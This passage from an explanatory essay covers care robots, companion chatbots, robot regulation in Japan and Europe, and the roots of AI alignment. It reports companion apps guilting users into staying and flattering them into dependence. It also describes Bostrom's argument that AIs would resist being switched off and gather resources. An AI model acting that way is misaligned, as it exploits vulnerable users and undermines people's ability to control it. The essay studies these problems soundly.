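That is a good argument for letting a particular person keep her robot, but a weaker one for public policy, because governments and care companies help decide how many carers there are. A robot that makes an understaffed home look adequate could keep it understaffed. In the home Wright studied, however, the robots didn't even save money, and residents risked getting less attention because staff were busy with the machines.

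Turkle's objection in *Alone Together* (2011) is about what people come to expect from company. She describes Miriam, an elderly woman who was upset by a break with her son, decided that PARO was sad too, and comforted it. The scene troubled Turkle because Miriam had nobody there who understood what losing a son's affection means. Turkle thinks such understanding depends on shared human experiences such as family, illness and the fear of death. She also predicts that people who get used to undemanding machines will find other people too demanding, a claim that researchers can test.

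The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objects to treating robots as persons. In a 2010 essay with the deliberately provocative title *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argues that people design robots, own them and choose their goals, and so remain responsible for what the robots do. Treating a robot as a person lets its maker escape some of that responsibility and diverts time and concern from people. Bryson accepts a robot pet as long as its owner can find out that it is a tool.

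People's jobs seem to predict their views better than their nationalities do. Designers tend to look at what happens while someone is using the robot, while carers tend to look at the rest of that person's day. These positions don't divide by country. Turkle and Breazeal worked at the same American university, and some of the firmest objections to care robots came from Japanese care workers.

### What companion chatbots added

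In the Australian trial, someone came to collect the seal after 15 minutes, but users can talk to companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI at any hour. These apps also store earlier conversations and cost far less than a robot. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers said they had tried an AI companion.

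In June 2026, Nomura, whose surveys compared attitudes to robots, told a panel of Japan's Consumer Commission that dependence begins with a habit that benefits someone. The person then loses control of the habit and continues even when it does harm (minutes, *人工知能（AI）技術の利用と消費者問題に関する専門調査会（第4回）議事録*, 2026). Long hours of use alone don't meet this definition, so a teenager who chats for hours but still sees friends and goes to school is probably not dependent.

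Nomura expects dependence on conversational AI to resemble both a gambling problem, in which a person can't stop using a tool, and a bad relationship, in which the person relies on a companion who always suits them. Flattery makes the second kind of dependence more likely, because a chatbot that agrees with everything helps users keep a view of themselves that a friend might question.

One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else", and another complained to her chatbot that it no longer seemed invested in their relationship. Software changes can also cause grief, as *CoMPASS* (2026) notes in its summary of research on an online community of people with AI partners. A company can change a chatbot's personality overnight, whereas AIBO's owners had years of warning that their robot dogs would wear out.

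Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship later. As Turkle would predict, heavier users at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people with less in-person contact had lower well-being.

The effect was very small, however. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average scored 0.17 standard deviations lower on time with other people. Multiplying this by the link between such time and well-being, about 0.14, gives a drop in well-being of 0.024 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Zhang and colleagues also measured chatbot use, human contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so lonely people may have turned to chatbots. The 63% of original participants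 who did not return may have fared better or worse than the rest.

Experiments are better at showing cause, though they are shorter. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a three-week trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. A larger trial by MIT and OpenAI in 2025 followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT most reported more loneliness and dependence, but because participants chose how much to chat, this finding again does not establish cause.

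*CoMPASS* cites a study in which some Replika users reported that the chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. A small average effect can hide both users like these and users who come to serious harm, so it is no reason to ignore the most vulnerable users.

The evidence about company behaviour is clearer. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps. When users said goodbye, five responded with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something, which kept people talking longer. The Sparrows' third premise, about the designers' intentions, was debatable for a toy seal but is easier to defend for software that makes leaving feel unkind, because the company profits from that feeling.

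### California, Europe and Japan respond

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that it covers AI systems that converse in natural language, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. PARO falls outside this definition because it makes only seal noises, but a talking robot that remembers its owner could be covered. The law requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have procedures for users at risk of suicide or self-harm.

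In September 2026 California added Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Most of its requirements take effect in July 2027. Companies must establish users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. If they allow children, they must assess risks before release, submit to independent audits and switch off long-term memory by default. PARO's makers used memory to strengthen users' bond with the robot, a feature California now treats as a hazard for children.

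Lawsuits contributed to these changes, much as they did after Robert Williams's death at Ford. This fits the liability explanation from the factory cases. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and within weeks the company announced parental controls. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later took part in negotiating Adam's Law. At least eight American states have also sued the company under consumer protection laws, according to Japan Today's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*.

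The EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, has no special category for companions. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that manipulates people or exploits weaknesses such as age or disability, but only if this distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A message that makes someone feel guilty for leaving and keeps them talking for another ten minutes would probably be legal. Sending such messages to an isolated person for years might be illegal, but a regulator would have to show the harm.

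The Act also bans AI that infers emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A care robot could therefore infer sadness from a resident's face, because the care home is not her workplace, but it might break the law by doing the same with staff. A chatbot that judges mood from typed words falls outside the ban, because text is not biometric data.

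Like SB 243, the AI Act requires companies to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI. Disclosure addresses deception but does little about dependence, because people can depend on something they know is a machine. Italy's data protection authority had acted earlier under privacy law, ordering Replika in February 2023 to stop processing Italians' data and citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

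Japan was still gathering evidence in mid-2026. *Japan confronts the dark side of its teenagers' AI addiction* (Ryall, 2026) reports a Cabinet Office study which found that more than half of teenage girls had asked AI for advice on personal problems. The concern also extends to older people. The Consumer Commission's panel heard of a survey in which 47.8% of women in their sixties and seventies said they trusted AI more than humans.

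One panel member suggested requiring companies to make chatbots less flattering. Nomura thought that companies would not do this voluntarily, because flattery keeps customers, and that Japan could not solve the problem alone. Japan's new national guidelines on children's internet use rely mainly on parents, according to News On Japan's *Japan Unveils Guidelines for Children's Internet Use*. The old factory rules similarly depended more on attentive people than on manufacturers. But the guidelines don't deal specifically with chatbots, and the government is also considering tighter rules for social media companies.

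### A shared worry with different remedies

Talking software has made emotional dependence a shared concern. According to CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction* (2026), China issued rules in July 2026 that require companion services to address emotional risks and limit excessive use. Governments with very different laws and public stories about machines took up the problem within a few years of one another. The spread of similar products explains that timing better than national attitudes do. The remedies still differ. California regulates design, the EU bans certain practices, and Japan has so far relied more on research and advice.

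Culture may matter more for how people become dependent on companion robots. Nomura argues that foreign questionnaires miss the Japanese concept of *amae*, the desire to be indulged and looked after, which differs from the English idea of dependence. He is developing a Japanese scale that includes it. *Amae* is a plausible reason for dependence to differ between countries, but nobody has measured such a difference yet. To do so, researchers would need to test such scales in several countries.

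No one knows how much a robot's body adds to the risk, either. Nomura wants to test whether people become more dependent on a lifelike android than on an obviously mechanical robot like C-3PO from *Star Wars*. If they do, a designer could reduce the risk by making the robot look less human, much as an engineer makes a robot arm safer by making it lighter. But that might also make the robot less comforting.

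## How did Japan and Europe regulate robots outside the factory?

A factory owner can fence off a robot and train everyone who goes near it. Neither measure works on a pavement or in a living room, where children and visitors will come near the robot without training. Japan and Europe both began looking for other rules in the early 2000s. A common summary is that Japan then promoted robots while Europe took precautions against them, and two meetings in early 2004 seem to support it.

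### Sanremo and Fukuoka

On 30 and 31 January 2004, roboticists, philosophers, lawyers and theologians met in Sanremo, Italy, for the first international symposium on roboethics, the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio had coined the word two years earlier. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) explained that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had faced the ethics of their work only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events", and that he wanted roboticists to start sooner.

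The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui sorted the views she heard there into three groups. Some participants thought their work was purely technical and carried no social responsibility. Others asked short-term questions, such as how a robot should treat old people. A third group had long-term worries, which in 2004 were about the gap between rich and poor countries or between young and old. Veruggio mentioned warnings about machines that copy themselves, but Cerqui's long-term group had other concerns.

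On 25 February, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, in southern Japan, signed the World Robot Declaration. They expected next-generation robots to be "partners that coexist with human beings", to help people physically and psychologically, and to contribute to a safe and peaceful society. They also wanted standards that would make the public more willing to accept robots, and they wanted public bodies to introduce robots first so that others would follow.

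The two texts treat responsibility differently. If a robot frightened a care home resident, Veruggio's approach would raise the question of what the robot's designer and the home's manager owed her. The Fukuoka declaration describes what robots will do for people but assigns no duties to anyone in particular. It mentions standards as a way to win acceptance, which was also the aim of the safety guidelines for the Aichi Expo a year later.

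Much of this contrast comes from comparing an ethics symposium with a trade fair, where a declaration will sound optimistic in any country. The participants also overlapped. According to Scuola di Robotica's closing report on Sanremo, *Primo Simposio Internazionale di Roboetica* (2004), Hirochika Inoue, a pioneer of Japan's humanoids, led a Japanese delegation there. Kazuo Tanie of AIST, the Japanese research institute where Šabanović later did her fieldwork, proposed that the robotics society of the IEEE, an international engineers' association, set up a committee on robot ethics, which it did the same year.

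Europeans also appealed to tradition. Veruggio quotes Paolo Dario, a roboticist from Pisa, telling a workshop at Waseda University in 2001 that "our European humanist culture" was a solid base for dealing with the new problems. Japanese engineers cited *karakuri* dolls in a similar way, and both appeals are equally hard to connect with any particular design.

### Testing robots on Japanese streets

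Japan set up its first zone for testing robots in public in November 2003, two months before the Sanremo meeting. It covered Fukuoka Prefecture and the cities of Fukuoka and Kitakyushu. Traffic law had no category for walking machines, so before the zone existed, researchers had no clear way to get permission to test them on public roads. Atsuo Takanishi's laboratory at Waseda tested two-legged robots there between 2004 and 2007. Osaka, Gifu, Kanagawa and Tsukuba later set up similar zones.

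*Roboethics*, a history by IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona, explains that the Japanese government found it hard to regulate encounters between people and robots in advance, so it decided to observe them in a "deregulated" zone. The zone was not fully deregulated, because the police still had to approve the tests.

A street test can reveal problems that nobody thought of in the laboratory, such as a robot mistaking a kerb for a shadow, but it is much less useful for showing that a robot is safe. Suppose a robot walks for 1,000 hours without hurting anyone. A robot that injures someone once every 333 hours on average would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same, since e^(−1000/333) is about 0.05. The test therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, that a robot working eight hours a day would injure someone every six weeks on average.

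The street tests eventually led to binding rules. Since April 2023, Japanese traffic law has let small, remotely supervised delivery robots use pavements at up to six kilometres an hour, after their operators notify the authorities. Later trials by delivery companies probably influenced this law more than Waseda's walking robots did. Japan moved slowly, taking almost twenty years to get from the first zone to a national rule.

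### The economy ministry's guidelines

Japan's economy ministry drafted safety guidelines for next-generation robots in 2006 and issued them in 2007. It asked manufacturers to fit enough sensors to keep robots from running into people, to prefer soft and light materials, and to provide emergency stop buttons. It also asked them to estimate risks, much as designers do under ISO 12100, although hardly any such robots were on sale yet.

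The ministry's guidelines made manufacturers responsible for preventing harm. A padded arm, for example, reduces injury whether or not the robot can detect what it has hit. Some foreign journalists compared the guidelines to the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being, but the comparison is misleading because Asimov's robots have to recognise harm and choose to avoid it.

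The guidelines were voluntary, but manufacturers had other reasons to be careful. Since 1995, Japanese law has let people injured by a defective product claim damages without proving the maker was negligent. Some companies also sought outside approval. In February 2014, Panasonic obtained ISO 13482 certification for Resyone, a care bed that turns into a wheelchair. ISO published that standard, which covers personal care robots, the same month.

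### The danger of behaviour that nobody can list

*Toward the Human–Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009), by Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun, who worked in Taiwan, argued that ordinary machine standards fall short because manufacturers can estimate only the risks they have thought of. A welding arm repeats a known movement in a known place, so engineers can list most of what might go wrong. But a robot that chooses its own actions in somebody's home will run into situations its designers never considered. The paper called the resulting danger open-texture risk.

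The term "open texture" comes from the philosophy of law. H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but whoever wrote it may not have thought about roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words clearly apply to some cases but not to others, and that new uncertain cases keep arising. An instruction that a robot must never harm anyone has the same problem. Pulling hard on an elderly woman's arm would usually harm her, but it might also keep her from falling downstairs.

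The number of possible situations also makes testing difficult. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a flat, such as whether the floor is wet or a child is visiting, can combine in slightly more than a million ways (2^20). Testing one combination a minute, day and night, would take a laboratory about two years, and each additional fact would double the time.

Weng and colleagues wanted engineers to build limits on autonomous behaviour into the robot, which they called "safety intelligence", and to develop those limits together with the law. But someone still has to write the limits, and Hart's problem returns if they use words like "harm". Physical limits don't depend on such words. The light, soft machines that the ministry preferred therefore also give some protection against hazards that nobody listed, though a robot strong enough to lift a patient gives less.

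### From the 2015 strategy to the AI law

By 2015 the Japanese government treated regulation as part of its industrial policy. Its *New Robot Strategy* included a plan to review the laws on roads, radio, aviation, medical devices and workplace safety. Officials were to remove rules that needlessly kept robots out and write new ones where robots needed them. IRI notes that the strategy's ethical concerns focused on nursing robots.

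Japan's parliament passed the country's first general AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The law set up a strategic headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to draw up a basic plan. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then give advice or guidance. The law does not impose fines or ban any type of system.

Japan's workplace safety law had asked robot makers to "endeavour" to prevent accidents. The AI law asks companies to endeavour to actively use AI, and to cooperate with government measures. This is the best evidence for describing Japan's approach as promotion. But other laws still apply. If a care robot filmed residents in the bathroom, its operator would have to answer for it under Japan's privacy law. If a robot dropped a resident, its maker could face a claim for a defective product.

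### Europe's roadmap and Britain's principles

EURON, an EU-funded network of European robotics researchers, followed up Sanremo with the *Roboethics Roadmap* (2006), to which more than fifty people contributed. The *Roadmap* looks about ten years ahead and focuses on the conduct of designers, manufacturers and users. It sets aside questions such as whether robots might become conscious or deserve rights.

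EURON advised professionals to follow the precautionary principle, which means acting against a threat to health or the environment before scientists have fully established its cause, but agreed that precaution should not paralyse research. Its roadmap recommended that operators be able to limit a humanoid's autonomy whenever they can't be sure it will behave correctly. It also proposed serial numbers and a recorder like an aircraft's black box, so that investigators could reconstruct what a robot had done.

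EURON's roadmap said that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet had to deal with dramatic situations, although factory robots had killed Robert Williams and Kenji Urada a quarter of a century earlier. It most likely overlooked such deaths because inspectors and insurers handled factory accidents, and few of them took part in debates on roboethics. The roadmap also said that in Japanese mythology machines "are always beneficial and friendly to humanity", but the Muromachi tale describes vengeful tools. It ended its advice on humanoids by asking roboticists to adopt the spirit of the Fukuoka declaration, so at least these Europeans saw no conflict between partnership with robots and precaution.

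None of this was binding, but Europe had a rule with some force for researchers. Veruggio reports that applicants for EU research funds had to describe the ethical issues their project raised and how they would handle them. A roboticist who ignored this requirement could lose a grant, but it did not apply to companies selling robots.

In 2010 two British research councils brought experts together to write rules that could replace Asimov's. Joanna Bryson, who objects to treating robots as persons, was among them. Their *Principles of Robotics* can be put briefly as follows:

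1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. People are responsible for what robots do, and should design and operate them to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should design them to be safe and secure.
4. Makers should not use a robot's appearance to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that it is a machine.
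5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The exception in the first principle would allow most military robots. The fourth principle would restrict a companion robot that pretends to suffer when its owner stops paying a subscription. The British experts also wrote seven messages to their fellow roboticists. According to IRI, these were meant to encourage responsible work and so gain the public's trust. The Fukuoka signatories had hoped that standards would do much the same.

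### Could a robot be an "electronic person"?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose civil law rules on robots. The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, the golem of Prague and Čapek's robots, all from famous Western stories that rarely appear in official documents. One of several options it asked the Commission to study was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause.

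The proposal was meant to help people harmed by a robot when they couldn't prove who was responsible. Suppose a care robot learns from a year in a woman's flat and then drops her. The manufacturer says the robot left the factory in good order, the software company blames what the robot learned in the flat, and her family did nothing unusual. If she can't prove that any of them was at fault or that the robot was defective, she may get nothing. If the robot itself were liable and had compulsory insurance, the insurer would pay without her having to prove either.

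In 2018, more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics objected to legal personality for robots in an open letter to the Commission. They thought that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly under the influence of science fiction. They also argued that none of the usual models for legal personality fitted. If the law treated a robot like a human being, the robot might acquire human rights, such as the right to dignity. A company can be a legal person because people act for it, and a trust likewise needs someone to manage it. One of the signatories was the legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans, whom a parliamentary committee had commissioned to study the subject.

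Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, had raised the more practical objection in 2017 that companies could use electronic persons to protect themselves from liability. If a robot held €100,000 and caused an injury that cost €400,000 (invented figures), the victim would be €300,000 short, while the company that designed the robot kept its profits.

Compulsory insurance could cover the shortfall without making the robot a legal person. The same resolution proposed insurance and a compensation fund, and motor insurers already pay crash victims even though cars aren't legal persons. Once there is insurance, personhood mainly adds a way for others to avoid paying.

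The Commission never proposed making robots electronic persons, and in 2020 Parliament itself stated that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU instead extended its rules on defective products. The new rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under them, software counts as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Courts may also presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

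The European Parliament considered making robots legal persons, even though Europeans supposedly fear robots. Japan's 2015 strategy did not suggest doing so, and PARO's entry in a Japanese family register is ceremonial. This difference is hard to explain by culture.

### The Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, Europe's new Machinery Regulation will apply to cleaning robots in railway stations as well as to welding arms. But robot vacuum cleaners for the home generally fall under separate rules on electrical goods.

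Several of the EU regulation's requirements deal with open-texture risk. A machine whose behaviour evolves through learning, or that works with some autonomy, must not act beyond its defined task and space. Designers can meet this rule without predicting everything the machine might do. If the station robot can't leave the main hall, it can't do anything unexpected at a platform edge, though it may still do so in the hall. The maker must also ensure that such a machine can record data about its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. EURON had recommended limits on autonomy and a black box seventeen years before the regulation was adopted.

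The regulation also makes an exception to self-certification for safety systems that use machine learning and whose behaviour evolves. An independent body has to assess these systems, because a manufacturer's own tests may provide little evidence of how they will behave later.

### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. It works largely like the European law on machinery, with the same technical files, CE marks and presumption of conformity. But it also protects fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, which the older rules on machines barely addressed.

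An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also count as high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who qualifies for public services. A council's software that decides how many hours of home care a woman receives could therefore be high-risk, even though it has no body and can't physically injure her.

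A single component can also raise both safety and rights problems. Suppose a robot's camera reliably detects people walking but often misses people in wheelchairs because few appeared in its training data. A mechanical engineer would call this a collision hazard, and a lawyer would also call it discrimination. The Act's rules on data quality address the unrepresentative training data that causes both problems.

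In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk products. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation and ensure a consistent level of protection. Robots that count as toys or medical devices remain directly under the Act if their AI is high-risk. The amendment also postponed several dates.

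| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for sensitive uses, such as hiring and access to public services |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

European trade unions objected. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to detect a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was to blame. They fear that manufacturers will have no equivalent AI rules to follow until 2028, and that the replacement rules will be weaker.

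Their concern about the replacement is reasonable, since nobody has yet seen its final text. The immediate loss is smaller than the forklift story suggests, because the Act's rules for AI in machinery were not due to apply until August 2027 and the amendment delays them by up to a year. The Machinery Regulation will also require a record of safety-related decisions from January 2027 if the brake counts as a system with evolving behaviour. Lawyers may well argue about whether that category includes a brake that learned before it was sold and hasn't changed since. The lack of rules on training data is the clearer gap, and those rules are the ones that would help the person in the wheelchair.

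According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by a French occupational-risk organisation, the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations without removing them, and the result depends on what the Commission writes.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo makes the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment is mostly cosmetic and only buys time.

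Part of the delay arose because the detailed standards that manufacturers were supposed to rely on were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the recognised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Without the others, a small robot maker would have to work out for itself how to prove that its training data are good enough.

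### Promotion or precaution?

Japan and the EU planned to spend roughly the same amount per person on robotics, so the funding figures don't support a contrast between an enthusiastic Japan and a cautious Europe. Under its 2015 strategy, Japan planned ¥100 billion of public and private investment in robot projects over five years, or about €740 million at the exchange rate of the time. The plan for Europe's SPARC programme was €2.8 billion over seven years, for a population about four times as large. Because the European programme was longer, its planned spending per person was lower each year. The two planned totals may cover different kinds of spending.

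European officials also promote robots and AI when they regulate them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official introduction to the law, presents it as a way to address risks and give Europe a leading role in the world. The European Union justified the 2026 amendment partly by the innovation and efficiency that AI can bring to machinery. Europe also worked with Japan. *Europe, Japan join forces to map out future of intelligent robots* (2008) described joint planning for machines that would move from the factory into homes and ordinary workplaces.

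Japan wrote safety guidelines for robots in homes and public places before there was much of a market for such robots. Europe had no equivalent guidelines in 2007, though its general machinery law already applied to many makers of these robots.

Japan and the EU still differ in how much they rely on binding law. Japan has relied on trials, guidelines and advice, and has added binding rules for narrow uses such as delivery. The EU requires manufacturers to meet legal duties before they sell a robot.

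The EU relied on binding law and Japan on voluntary guidelines, and the way each government works explains this at least as well as national attitudes to machines do. The EU bases its product laws on its power to maintain a single market, and voluntary advice can't stop its 27 member governments from writing different rules. Japan is already a single market, and the economy ministry that wrote the robot guidelines is also responsible for helping the industry grow. It can call manufacturers to a meeting and expect most of them to come.

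Britain offers a small test of this explanation. If European culture produced Europe's binding rules, Britain should have kept writing similar ones after leaving the EU. Instead, in 2023 the British government chose to guide AI through principles without a new law, an approach closer to Japan's. It had also not adopted specific rules for care robots in the home by 2025, when the report described by Loughborough University called for them.

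## How did the American concern with autonomy become AI alignment?

AI alignment owes less to military robots than its American setting suggests. It grew out of a worry among a few mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers about what happens when a machine follows its instructions exactly and the instructions are wrong. Meanwhile, the American armed forces paid for Shakey, the driverless-vehicle races and many of the other machines that made autonomy a practical subject, but their main safety question was who decides to use force.

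### A weapon that checks its own use of force

In 2006 the US Army began funding research into how an armed robot could obey the laws of war. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the project and reported on it in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009). Arkin thought such robots might eventually behave more ethically in battle than soldiers, partly because a robot needn't fire out of fear or revenge.

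Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within a safe speed. It sits between the software that suggests an action and the hardware that would carry it out. Suppose the software suggests firing at a truck. The governor first checks whether the sensors have identified the truck with enough certainty, using a threshold set before the mission. It then checks a list of prohibitions, such as firing near a religious building, and blocks the shot if any applies. Even if none applies, the robot may fire only if its orders for that mission require it. Finally, the governor compares weapons and firing positions to find the combination likely to do the least harm to bystanders. When it blocks a shot, it reports the reason to the operator.

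Arkin acknowledged that the design assumes sensors will one day tell fighters from civilians accurately. With a hypothetical threshold of 95% certainty, a robot that fired at 200 targets that only just met the threshold would fire at about ten civilians without breaking any of its rules.

Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) contrasted this work with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which may not hurt anyone. Ramos (2026) objects in *We Shot the Wrong People*, drawing on his service in an American Ranger platoon that fought for twenty-seven hours in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2009. Exhausted soldiers make terrible mistakes, which supports Arkin's case, but Ramos still wants a person to make the judgment.

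Arkin's laboratory later argued that robots caring for old people and children need similar checks. This extended the American military approach to care robots, but as a way to filter their actions rather than a theory of their goals.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense chose to regulate the people who develop and use autonomous weapons. Its Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles are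 exempt from this approval. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

The word "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. An article in War on the Rocks notes that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and argues that the judgment that counts is the one a person makes before launching it. On that reading, a commander could conclude that only enemy vehicles use a road and send a drone that picks its own target there forty minutes later. No one would have to check whether a school bus had turned onto the road in the meantime.

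Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed a chance to clarify ambiguities in the 2012 text. The legal scholar Dan Saxon has traced how officials drafted the phrase and compares it with a rival standard, "meaningful human control", which a British campaign group had proposed. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

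The practical reason for autonomy has hardly changed since the first military robots. According to War on the Rocks, communications will be unreliable in any fighting in the Pacific, so a weapon that needs constant instructions would be useless there. In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo had set deadlines for it by 2 December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These policies would be hard to explain if Americans had a general cultural fear of autonomous machines.

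### Asimov's laws and Wiener's bottle factory

Asimov, an American writer and biochemist, set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the story "Runaround" (1942). The first law says that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The second says that it must obey people unless this conflicts with the first law. The third says that it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the first two. Asimov was tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers, and wanted to write about robots as engineered products with built-in safeguards.

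Asimov's safeguards can fail even when each law works as designed. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. They give the order casually, so it has little force, and the manufacturer has strengthened the robot's self-protection because the model is expensive. The danger grows as the robot approaches the pool. At a certain distance, the laws of obedience and self-protection balance, and the robot circles the pool while the men's protection from the sun deteriorates. Anyone installing the laws in a real robot would need to specify how to weigh them against each other, as well as what "harm" means.

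Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, moved the problem from fiction to engineering. During the Second World War he worked on predicting the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns, and in 1947 he publicly refused to help with missile research. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. A program that learned to play checkers could already beat the man who wrote it after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

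Such a machine can also be too fast for anyone to correct. Wiener compared its owner to a patient whose muscles work but who falls over because the nerves don't report the position of the legs. The owner may have a working off switch but not know that it's time to press it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner realised that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they can't easily interrupt must be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation".

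He applied the same reasoning to war. A machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons would have to learn from war games, since enough real experience to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the points in the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the current fear of machine domination to Wiener's essay. Wiener took seriously the novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to control people. But his argument about the difference between stated and intended purposes also applies to machines that do not seek control, such as the bottle factory in his example.

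### From I. J. Good to Stuart Russell

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war. In 1965 he argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could do the same. Good called this repeated improvement an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

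A machine that redesigns itself would improve ever faster only if improvements didn't get harder to find too quickly. If the first redesign took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, any number of redesigns would fit into two years. But if each improvement were twice as hard to find as the last, a machine that doubled its capability each time would still need a year for each redesign, and progress would stay steady.

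Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded an institute in 2000 to build a machine more intelligent than humans. Within a few years he had decided that such a machine would not be benevolent unless somebody first worked out how to make it so, and he turned the institute towards that problem. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. He also argued, building on the work of the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, that machines with very different goals would have the same reasons to stay switched on and gather resources.

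Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, helped to make the subject respectable among engineers. He called it the problem of "value alignment". He also campaigned against autonomous weapons, backing an open letter in 2015 and appearing in a 2017 film about tiny drones that hunt people down. His two causes rest on different arguments. A drone that kills exactly the people its owner selected is doing what its owner intended, so the problem lies with the owner rather than the machine's alignment.

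People such as Wiener and Russell connected the military and theoretical lines of thought, which sometimes also shared vocabulary. The Pentagon's directive requires "governable" AI, which people can switch off if it behaves in unintended ways, and in 2024 DARPA named a programme on the ethics of military autonomy ASIMOV. The two lines rarely met in research. Arkin's governor filters actions by rules people wrote in advance, while alignment researchers worry about systems that learn their aims. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gave many machine-learning researchers their first list of alignment problems, mentions the military implications of autonomy among the worries it sets aside.

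### Why a cleaning robot might close its eyes

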